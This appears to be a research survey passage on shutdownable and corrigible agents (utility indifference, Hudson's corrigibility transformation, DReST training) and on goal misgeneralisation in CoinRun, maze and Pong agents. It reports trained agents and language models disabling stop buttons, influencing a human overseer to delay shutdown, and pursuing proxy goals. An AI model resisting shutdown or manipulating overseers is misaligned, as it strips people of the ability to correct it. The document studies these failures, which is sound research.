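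Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep its other machines stoppable. Suppose it is writing software for construction equipment, and making the equipment obey the stop button would lower normal utility by 0.1. Leaving this feature out would lower shutdown utility by 1,000 if somebody pressed the button. The agent leaves it out, because its compensation rises by 1,000 and cancels the loss. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. They consider the equipment problem harder, because it comes from the same compensation that makes the agent indifferent. They trained no agents, so all these results are about optimal behaviour.

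### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids having to put a price on shutdown. Hudson defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor. People can change the goal by sending an update through a proper channel, and shutdown counts as an update. Let $A^*(s)$ be the set of actions that are optimal in state $s$, and $A^*_C(s)$ the same set if updates had no effect on the goal in some set of states $C$. The goal is corrigible if

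$$A^*(s)=A^*_C(s)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } C,$$

which means that the prospect of an update never changes what it is best to do.

To make a goal corrigible, the designer first lets the agent refuse updates for free. Along with each ordinary action $a$, the agent chooses either to refuse any update ($a_0$) or to accept it ($a_1$). Disabling the button is now a waste of effort, because refusing achieves the same thing at no cost. The designer then works out $Q_G(s,a_0)$, the return under the original goal $G$ from taking the action and refusing updates, and pays this amount whether the agent refuses or not. Accepting earns a small bonus $\delta$ on top:

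$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf 1[i=1].$$

The discount factor for the new reward is zero, so the agent considers only the next reward, but $Q_G$ already includes the long-term consequences under the original goal.

With $\delta=1$, the robot in the busy hospital gets a reward of 20 for carrying on if it refuses updates and 21 if it accepts them. If it disables the button, it gets 19 or 20 respectively. In the quiet hospital, it gets 5 or 6 for carrying on and 4 or 5 for disabling the button. The robot therefore carries on and accepts updates in both hospitals. It would do so for any positive $\delta$, because the bonus only has to break a tie between accepting and refusing. The robot gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

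Hudson proved that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided that the original goal does not include its own survival. Until the first update, the agent also achieves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation, assuming that the world responds to its actions in the same way whatever its goal is. An extended version covers other agents that the agent creates. It lets the agent refuse updates on their behalf and penalises it for creating agents without the same property, but the designer must be able to list the actions that would create such agents.

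In a new environment, the guarantee has two weak points. If disabling the button loses the robot no reward there, disabling it ties with carrying on, so the robot may do either. $Q_G$ also depends on the dynamics, so someone has to recalculate it or the agent has to relearn it. Hudson points out that even with a bad estimate, the agent prefers to accept updates, because the same estimate appears in both rewards. But the agent can still choose the wrong ordinary action. If the estimate overrates disabling the button by more than 1, the robot will disable the button and then accept any update that still reaches it.

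### What the agents learnt

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, agents had to cross two tiles on the way to a goal worth 32. Each tile shut the agent down 90% of the time, unless the agent went to a button that disabled that tile. Only one tile counted as a proper channel, and agents could also refuse its commands. With both tiles active, agents trained on the transformed reward accepted proper shutdown in 89% of 64 runs, close to the maximum of 90%, compared with 6% for ordinary agents.

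Agents with a bonus of 128 for accepting shutdown did so in only 9% of runs. The bonus was worth four times as much as the goal, so the best policy under this reward would have accepted shutdown, and would even have kept stepping back onto the tile until a command came, but the agents didn't learn it. Hudson had first trained all the agents on routes that refused shutdown, which may have made that behaviour hard to unlearn. The bonus of 128 arrives only when a shutdown happens, while the transformed reward favours acceptance at every step. The experiment shows that the transformed reward was easier to learn from, which is separate from the advantage in the theorem.

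Another group of agents had no option to refuse. When only the proper tile was active, they disabled it in 80% of runs. All these tests used the same four combinations of active tiles as training, so they don't show what happens in a new environment.

In the second gridworld, agents earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that replaced the agent's policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Hudson tested the trained agents on 1,024 random layouts at each of three fruit densities, and repeated the process with 32 random seeds. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which agents accepted an update.

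| Squares with fruit | Transformed reward | Bonus of 64 | No option to refuse | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97.7 | 96.4 | 30.0 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 98.2 | 88.0 | 47.9 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 95.0 | 74.4 | 64.5 | 5.1 |

Agents that couldn't refuse learnt to avoid the supervised fruit. Agents with the large bonus often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one, so they were seeking correction for its own sake. The results on random layouts are some evidence that agents still accept correction when the same objects are rearranged. Hudson attributes the drop from 96% to 74% to how rarely agents received the bonus, but this result is harder to interpret because Hudson doesn't say whether each density had its own training run.

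### Rewarding a random choice of how long to run

Thornley and colleagues instead try to train an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down. When two runs last equally long, the agent should prefer the one in which it achieves more, but it should have no preference between runs of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses each.

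Their agents collect coins in a gridworld that shuts down after a few steps unless the agent presses a button to delay it. Each agent plays the same grid many times in a row and cannot tell how many games it has already played. In game $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{N-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier games in the series that lasted as long as this one, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the largest total available in a game of this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

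Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer games, and the power of $\lambda$ reduces the reward for lengths the agent has already chosen often. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has played ten short games earns 0.59 times the usual reward for another short game and 1.69 times for a long one. The agent can't keep count of its past choices, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

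Thornley and colleagues measure these two behaviours separately. If $L$ is the length of a game and $C$ the value of the coins collected,

$$\text{usefulness}=\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid L=l]}{\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[C\mid L=l]},\qquad \text{neutrality}=-\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\log_2\Pr(L=l).$$

With two lengths, both measures have a maximum of 1. Every policy optimal under DReST provably reaches both maximums.

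Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that an agent that picks lengths at random wouldn't also choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside these grids it chooses between gambles over how long it will run. Thornley proved that having no preference between lengths, together with some other conditions, implies that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown normally means giving something up, so the agent wouldn't resist. But the DReST theorem guarantees only the random choice of length, so whether a trained agent also meets the other conditions is an empirical question.

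Thorstad objects that the usefulness score doesn't measure how much an agent loses by being neutral. Suppose a coin worth 2 is within reach by default, and one worth 4 is within reach if the agent delays shutdown. An agent that always delays collects 4 and a fully neutral one averages 3, yet both score 1 for usefulness. If the second coin were worth 400, the averages would be 400 and 201, but the scores would be the same. The loss from neutrality therefore depends on the environment. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, because they act like agents that try to do well but are certain they can't affect how long they will run. Hudson replies that their choices may depend heavily on what would happen in very unlikely cases, which could make them perform poorly or even resist correction.

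### Tests on unseen grids and tasks

The original experiments, in nine small gridworlds, used agents that store a separate set of action probabilities for each state. The agents became useful and neutral, but they have no stored probabilities for a grid they have never visited.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on other grids that were not reflections, rotations or shifted copies of the training grids. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with a default reward given only for collecting coins.

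| Agent | Usefulness, training | Usefulness, test | Neutrality, training | Neutrality, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

Much of the behaviour carried over to the new grids. The DReST agents were more useful there than the default agents. Cullen and colleagues think this is because choosing at random discourages memorisation. Variety in training also helped. In shorter runs with PPO, increasing the number of training grids from 34 to 976 raised test neutrality from 0.52 to 0.81 and test usefulness from 0.51 to 0.74.

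Still, the agents fell about a quarter short of the optimum, which is 1 on both measures, on new grids. Cullen and colleagues say that their theory requires only some randomness, and a neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. But 0.75 is an average, so it could also come from perfect neutrality in three quarters of the grids and none in the rest, where the argument against resistance would not apply.

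They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task and then offered it a chance to influence a human overseer. In their example, the model has a 90% chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of a late one with 46. If it influences the overseer, the chance of a late shutdown rises to 75%, but it gets 8 coins after an early shutdown and 30 after a late one. Influencing the overseer raises the expected total from 23.5 to 24.5 but gives fewer coins at either time, so a neutral agent would never do it. The model trained on the default reward influenced the overseer on 91% of such prompts, and the DReST model on 47%. That is a large reduction, but 47% is also roughly what one would expect if DReST had just taught the model to choose at random.

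A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, tests that explanation with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both reached almost perfect usefulness and neutrality on kinds of task that were not in their training. On 500 prompts that offered a costly way to delay shutdown, Qwen's average probability of taking it was 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 afterwards. Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. If training had only made the models choose at random, both averages would have moved closer to 0.5. Delaying shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards. But a neutral policy would have a probability of zero, so the models were still only partly neutral on these prompts.

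Further tests varied how influencing shutdown affected the score. Qwen tended to influence shutdown when doing so improved the score at every length, was close to indifferent when it left the score unchanged, and weakly avoided it when it made the score worse. This is roughly what neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant even when influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, so it had apparently learnt something closer to avoiding any influence on the shutdown time. Both models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, where the reward did not determine how they should treat gambles.

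## Does a policy trained on the correct reward pursue it in a new environment?

A delivery robot that trains in only one building may learn "turn right" instead of "avoid the ward", even if its reward includes the full ward penalty. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this kind of policy error in neural networks trained on video games, and several later papers test remedies on the same games.

### Capable behaviour with a low score

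Goal misgeneralisation, unlike reward hacking, produces a low score on the training reward. A loss of competence also lowers the score, so Langosco and colleagues needed another way to recognise capable behaviour when they formally defined goal misgeneralisation.

Their solution is to compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

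One definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of the path a policy takes in a new environment. The first is the probability of that path if an agent is pursuing one of many possible rewards, weighted by how plausible each reward is beforehand. The second is its probability under a "device", a rule for choosing actions that has not been optimised towards a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

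They calculated both in a small gridworld where each possible goal was to reach one particular square. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a policy that kept going to the goal's former square, and 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and behaved randomly anywhere else. In larger environments the calculation becomes intractable, and it is hard to decide which goals to include. For the video games, Langosco and colleagues instead proposed a plausible goal and checked whether it fitted the agent's behaviour.

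Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any learning system. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if we can view the model as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They also require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new environment, and provisionally take this to mean that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task. Otherwise, they class the failure as one of capability.

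### Varied in one way, uniform in another

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for an agent to keep its skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the change, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not in the new environment. The training environments must therefore vary in ways that teach skills, but not in ways that separate the proxy from the reward. Training on thousands of layouts with the coin always at the same end, then moving the coin, meets both conditions.

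*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma about two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation. Suppose that in some new situation every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. Then a training process that may return any capable agent optimal for the first goal in training may return one that misgeneralises. This failure isn't certain even when these conditions hold, and how likely it is depends on the learning method.

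### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a computer-generated level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then placed it at random, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

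An agent that ignores the coin will often pick it up by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that, in *CoinRun*, a script that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and an agent trained in the standard way got it in 59.1%. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. If an agent that only runs right misses the coin in about 45% of the randomised levels, as the script did, it loses only $0.02\times0.445$, or 0.9%, of the reward available in training. The network could evidently learn to pursue the coin, but only when doing so earned at least slightly more reward in training than running right.

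Other forms of variety in training helped less. In a maze game, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese. In the randomised 2% of CoinRun levels, by contrast, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

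Choosing which levels to add is a separate problem, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues approach through minimax regret. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the effect of an agent's training history.

In a second maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is an error depends on what the designer meant, because the training reward did not specify whether colour or shape mattered. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, its goal misgeneralised.

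In the third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open another chest. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display in the corner of the screen. Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for the reward even in training.

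### Bad leaders and redundant questions

One of Shah and colleagues' cases is an agent that other researchers built to learn by watching. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often showed the right order for part of the episode, and the agent learnt to follow it and remember the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always chose wrongly, the agent followed that bot too and scored far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability that did much less damage.

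In two of their gridworlds, the agent's own progress created the new situation, rather than any outside change to the environment. One rewarded collecting apples and penalised being caught by monsters, which an agent could destroy by picking up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around during training, but in 200-step tests they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

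In the other gridworld, an agent learnt continuously while chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it chopped so badly that any improvement raised its reward. Once it chopped well, it usually cleared the forest, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some trees standing.

The language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was. All ten examples were consistent with asking the user at least one question before answering, even though the prompt said to give the value once all the variables were known.

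They are less sure about InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learnt to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But its developers had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters might have preferred that answer, in which case the reward was at fault. We can't tell which explanation is right from the behaviour alone, without knowing how the raters would have scored it.

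Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the effect, and acknowledge that these say little about how common it is.

### Why the proxy is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are denser or simpler than the reward. Moving right helps throughout a CoinRun level, so a successful episode reinforces it many times, while recognising the coin matters only at the end. Keys are likewise a more frequent target than chests. The agent's choice of the yellow gem suggests that colour was simpler for that network to use than shape. Similarly, human evolution favoured leaving descendants, but people mostly care about more immediate things such as food and love.

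A proxy can also be more visible. The agents in these experiments had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. A map of the parts of the image that influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

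The actor and the critic learnt different proxies from a single training run on one correct reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached it.

### Adding the missing information

Telling the agent in words what to do does not necessarily fix this. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* (2023), Kim, Seo and colleagues trained policies to imitate expert players of CoinRun and the two mazes. A policy that also received the instruction "The goal is to collect the coin" still often failed to collect the coin once it was moved. The instruction was the same in every demonstration, so the policy could imitate the experts perfectly without using it.

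The researchers' own method uses a pretrained model that matches images with text. At each step, the model scores how well the current screen fits the instruction, and the policy learns to choose actions that reach a given total score. The score rises as the agent approaches the coin, wherever the coin is. With the matching model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, the policy succeeded 72% as often in the changed CoinRun levels as an expert trained on those levels, but only 36% and 41% as often in the mazes. When the researchers replaced the coin with a blue gem and changed the instruction to match, their method scored 79% and the text-only policy 64%.

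Armstrong and colleagues had their agent learn more than one reward hypothesis. It trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then recorded images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved and it received no reward. A proprietary algorithm used both sets of images to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. The agent could maximise their average, or show a person one high-scoring image for each and ask which reward was correct.

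| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always goes right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent maximising the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Agent told which reward is correct | 71.7% |

A single answer from a person therefore helped a good deal, and the agent that got it would turn back for a coin it had passed. However, that agent first trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved, using its chosen reward. Langosco's agents did not get this extra training.

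Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, prompted GPT-4 to analyse a maze agent's behaviour, and 80% of its responses noted that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. For the last third of the agent's training, they used this reward model in the original mazes. The agent generalised better than an ordinary agent for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, and about equally well for three.

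All three remedies work by adding information that the original reward and levels did not contain. The reward model did not help when the cheese was always in the corner, because even a correct penalty for going to an empty corner has no effect if the corner is never empty.

### Policies that people can read

Researchers can also look for the shortcut before the environment changes. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about what the agent sees. In one gridworld, the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree solved it reliably, but the researchers could see from its questions that it had learnt only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It got stuck when they moved the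 goal and the lava. After retraining with both in random positions, the new tree looked for the goal and went to it.

Neural networks got stuck in the same way, but they had no readable rule that could be used to predict this. However, Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that trees struggle with complex inputs such as images and text.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a shortcut in the video game *Pong*. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent. When the researchers hid the opponent, ordinary agents failed to catch the ball. Maps of what the network attended to had not revealed this shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player. The researchers'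 own agents choose actions using a list of named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. A person can read the resulting rules, and removing the opponent's position from the list forced the agent to use the ball.

Such shortcuts seem to be common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of them chosen to be no harder for people. In one, the cars in a road-crossing game stood still. Every type of agent scored significantly lower on the variations overall, though one type still averaged above human level. People, whom the researchers tested on 15 games, adapted far better. The lower scores are good evidence that the agents had learnt something too narrow, but they don't show whether the agents pursued the wrong goal or lacked the skill to achieve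 the right one in the changed games.

### Does the policy have a goal?

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. infer a policy's goals from its behaviour, whereas *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) starts from what reward does during training. In the common methods that adjust a policy directly, reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin therefore strengthens whatever computations recognise the rubbish and pick it up. Turner expects the robot to carry on tidying even if it later discovers that a button delivers the reward, because nothing in its history has reinforced pressing buttons.

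Training selects policies for high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that it tries everything, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

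Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a system that understands the world well will usually earn more reward by choosing actions for the reward it expects than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour systems that do this. Incomplete exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes, another researcher, took a position in between. He argued that if reward and task completion coincide early on, the agent may come to want either, and an agent that already wants to complete the task may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He claimed only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

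The main disagreement is about how often reward and task differ during training, and how well the agent can detect the difference. If they never differ, "get reward" is one of several goals that fit the data, along with "get the coin" and "go right". When human raters provide the reward, small differences arise constantly, which makes reward seeking a more serious possibility in language models.

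The agent that followed a bad leader is evidence for Turner's view. It could see its reward falling, and a policy that pursued reward would have tried another order. But it was a single agent, and it probably understood much less about the world than the systems Christiano had in mind.

Describing a policy by its goal leads to different predictions than describing it by its habits when the usual means stop working. Suppose the delivery robot has learnt to turn right at the entrance, and the ward is now on the right-hand route. If the turn is clear, a robot whose goal is to reach that route and a robot with only the habit of turning right will both turn right. Now suppose a cupboard blocks the turn, but a side door further along the left corridor also leads to the right-hand route. The robot with the goal will go through the side door and into the ward. The robot with only the habit has no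 learnt response, so it may stop, or go left and deliver the medicine safely.

By this standard, the CoinRun agent had more than a fixed routine, because it got past obstacles in levels it had never seen. Yet it ran through the wall to which its own critic assigned the highest value, so "go right" describes its behaviour better than any destination does. The behaviour of the agent that chased pictures of keys looks more like a habit triggered by the wrong image. In the monster gridworld, the behaviour of agents trained on short episodes was between pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy, as they collected somewhat fewer shields than an agent that pursued only shields would have.

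This distinction is harder to make in *Pong*. Watching the opponent's paddle is the same sort of shortcut as running to the end of the level, since both rely on something that coincided with success during training. Yet the CoinRun agent appears to pursue the wrong goal competently, while the *Pong* agent appears to have lost the ability to play. A test such as the blocked turn can show the degree to which a policy pursues a goal flexibly, but researchers still have to guess what the goal is.

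The effect of better training depends on how flexible the policy is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with learnt models of the world and of reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce failures of competence. But if the model of reward is biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal. The robot that merely turns right at the entrance would gain nothing from a better map of the hospital, but the one trying to reach the right-hand route could use the map to find the side door.

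## Which training environments teach the intended goal?

If the hospital corrects the patched robot's reward and keeps training the same robot, the robot starts with a habit of turning right, because it received extra reward for doing so over thousands of deliveries. Its earlier training may therefore affect what it learns from the corrected reward.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much agents keep from earlier training. Their agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes, earning 1 for reaching a goal object and losing 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Each goal was red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals. They then trained eight copies of each agent again, one on each red or black goal, which made 108 agents in all.

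To measure preferences, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. Some test objects had a colour or shape that no training goal had. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects.

### Early goals persist

These agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. In fact they were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent prefers one object to the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties. (This figure also covers 190 agents from a later experiment.)

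Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the result depends on the particular features. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow diagonal line also favoured colour over shape. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

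Agents also kept their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

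### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, $w$, and simulates how training changes them. An object's colour and shape are written as a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros, and its value to the agent is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

All agents share the same matrix $S$, which determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the maze contains only this object, the predicted probability of reaching it is $P=e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.

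The method simulates a round of training by adjusting $w$ in small steps to increase $P+\tau h(P)$, where $h(P)$ is the entropy of the outcome. The entropy term stops $P$ from reaching 1. Training settles when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.81 at the fitted $\tau$. The second round starts from the first round's final $w$.

Every step changes $w$ in the same direction, $S^{\top}\phi$, so the total effect of a round on any other object $\phi'$ has a simple form:

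$$\Delta v'=\Big(\frac1\tau-v\Big)\,\frac{\phi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}.$$

The first factor is how far the goal's value still has to rise, and the second is a measure of how similar the other object is to the goal. With the fitted numbers, training that raises the value of a red cross by 1 also raises the value of a blue cross by about 0.63 and the value of a red ring by about 0.25.

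The main patterns also appear in a simplified case where all features have the same learning rate and do not affect one another. Every value starts at zero, and training continues until the goal's value reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
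| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second round begins, because it is red. Only 0.5 remains to be learnt, and red and cross share it equally. This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, although it trained on crosses more recently. Training in the opposite order reverses that preference. In the last row, the goals have no feature in common, so the order makes no difference. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

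The full model was fitted to 298 agents and compared with simpler versions. The table shows the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better.

| Model | Training sequences left out of the fit | Two-goal agents, after fitting only to one-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the goals | 0.155 | 0.202 |
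| Ignoring all but the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting a separate value for every feature to each agent's own choices would give 0.125, so the model achieves nearly nine tenths of the improvement over guessing that is possible with values of this form. It uses 57 fitted numbers instead of 2,980. Ignoring the earlier goal makes the predictions much worse. The order matters much less overall, although it has a large effect in some cases. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used one network design, so the fitted feature strengths may not apply elsewhere.

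The other 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward. In the model, a distractor adds a term to each step that lowers the value of its features, and the term is larger the more often the agent goes for the distractor. This suggests that an old goal can be removed by training with distractors that share its features. Blue keeps its value during training on a red cross because the mazes contain nothing blue, so valuing blue never reduces the agent's reward. Similarly, the hospital's robot needs to train in a building where its old habit conflicts with the corrected reward.

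### Two standards for training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for a proxy goal $\tilde R$ is also best for the true goal $R$. They call it $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible.

Their standard example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. When the cheese is in the top left corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" produce the same path, so training on that level cannot separate them. Moving the cheese usually makes the level distinguishing. The definition requires only one bad policy because a mouse heading for the corner may have two equally short routes, only one of which passes the cheese.

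Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in use. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so assume it stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short of the best true return there by more than $\beta C$.

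The proof constructs the policy by choosing, for each level, a policy that is best for the proxy. In each distinguishing level, it chooses one that loses more than $C$. In the other levels, any such policy loses nothing. The loss in a distinguishing level is at most 1, so the average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In use, the constructed policy loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

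For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, getting the cheese is worth 1, and training can stop once the average return is within 2% of the optimum. A mouse that always goes to the corner misses the cheese only in the distinguishing levels, so its average return is 0.99 and training can stop there. If the cheese is never on the mouse's way to the corner after deployment, its return falls to 0.

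Minimax regret replaces the average with the worst level:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Reg}^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all the levels available for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in use, whatever the mix of levels there. Their policies can see which level they are in, so one policy can behave optimally in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so in any mixture of levels.

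The corner mouse has a regret of 1 in its worst level, far above the tolerance of 0.02. Training to this standard can stop only when the mouse gets, on average, at least 98% of the cheese's value wherever the cheese might be.

The average standard also gives a stronger guarantee as distinguishing levels become more common. If a fraction $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing and average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, average regret on the distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this bound is 0.2 when 10% of levels are distinguishing. When only 1% are, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because regret can't exceed 1. The first theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but the learning algorithm may still find a good one.

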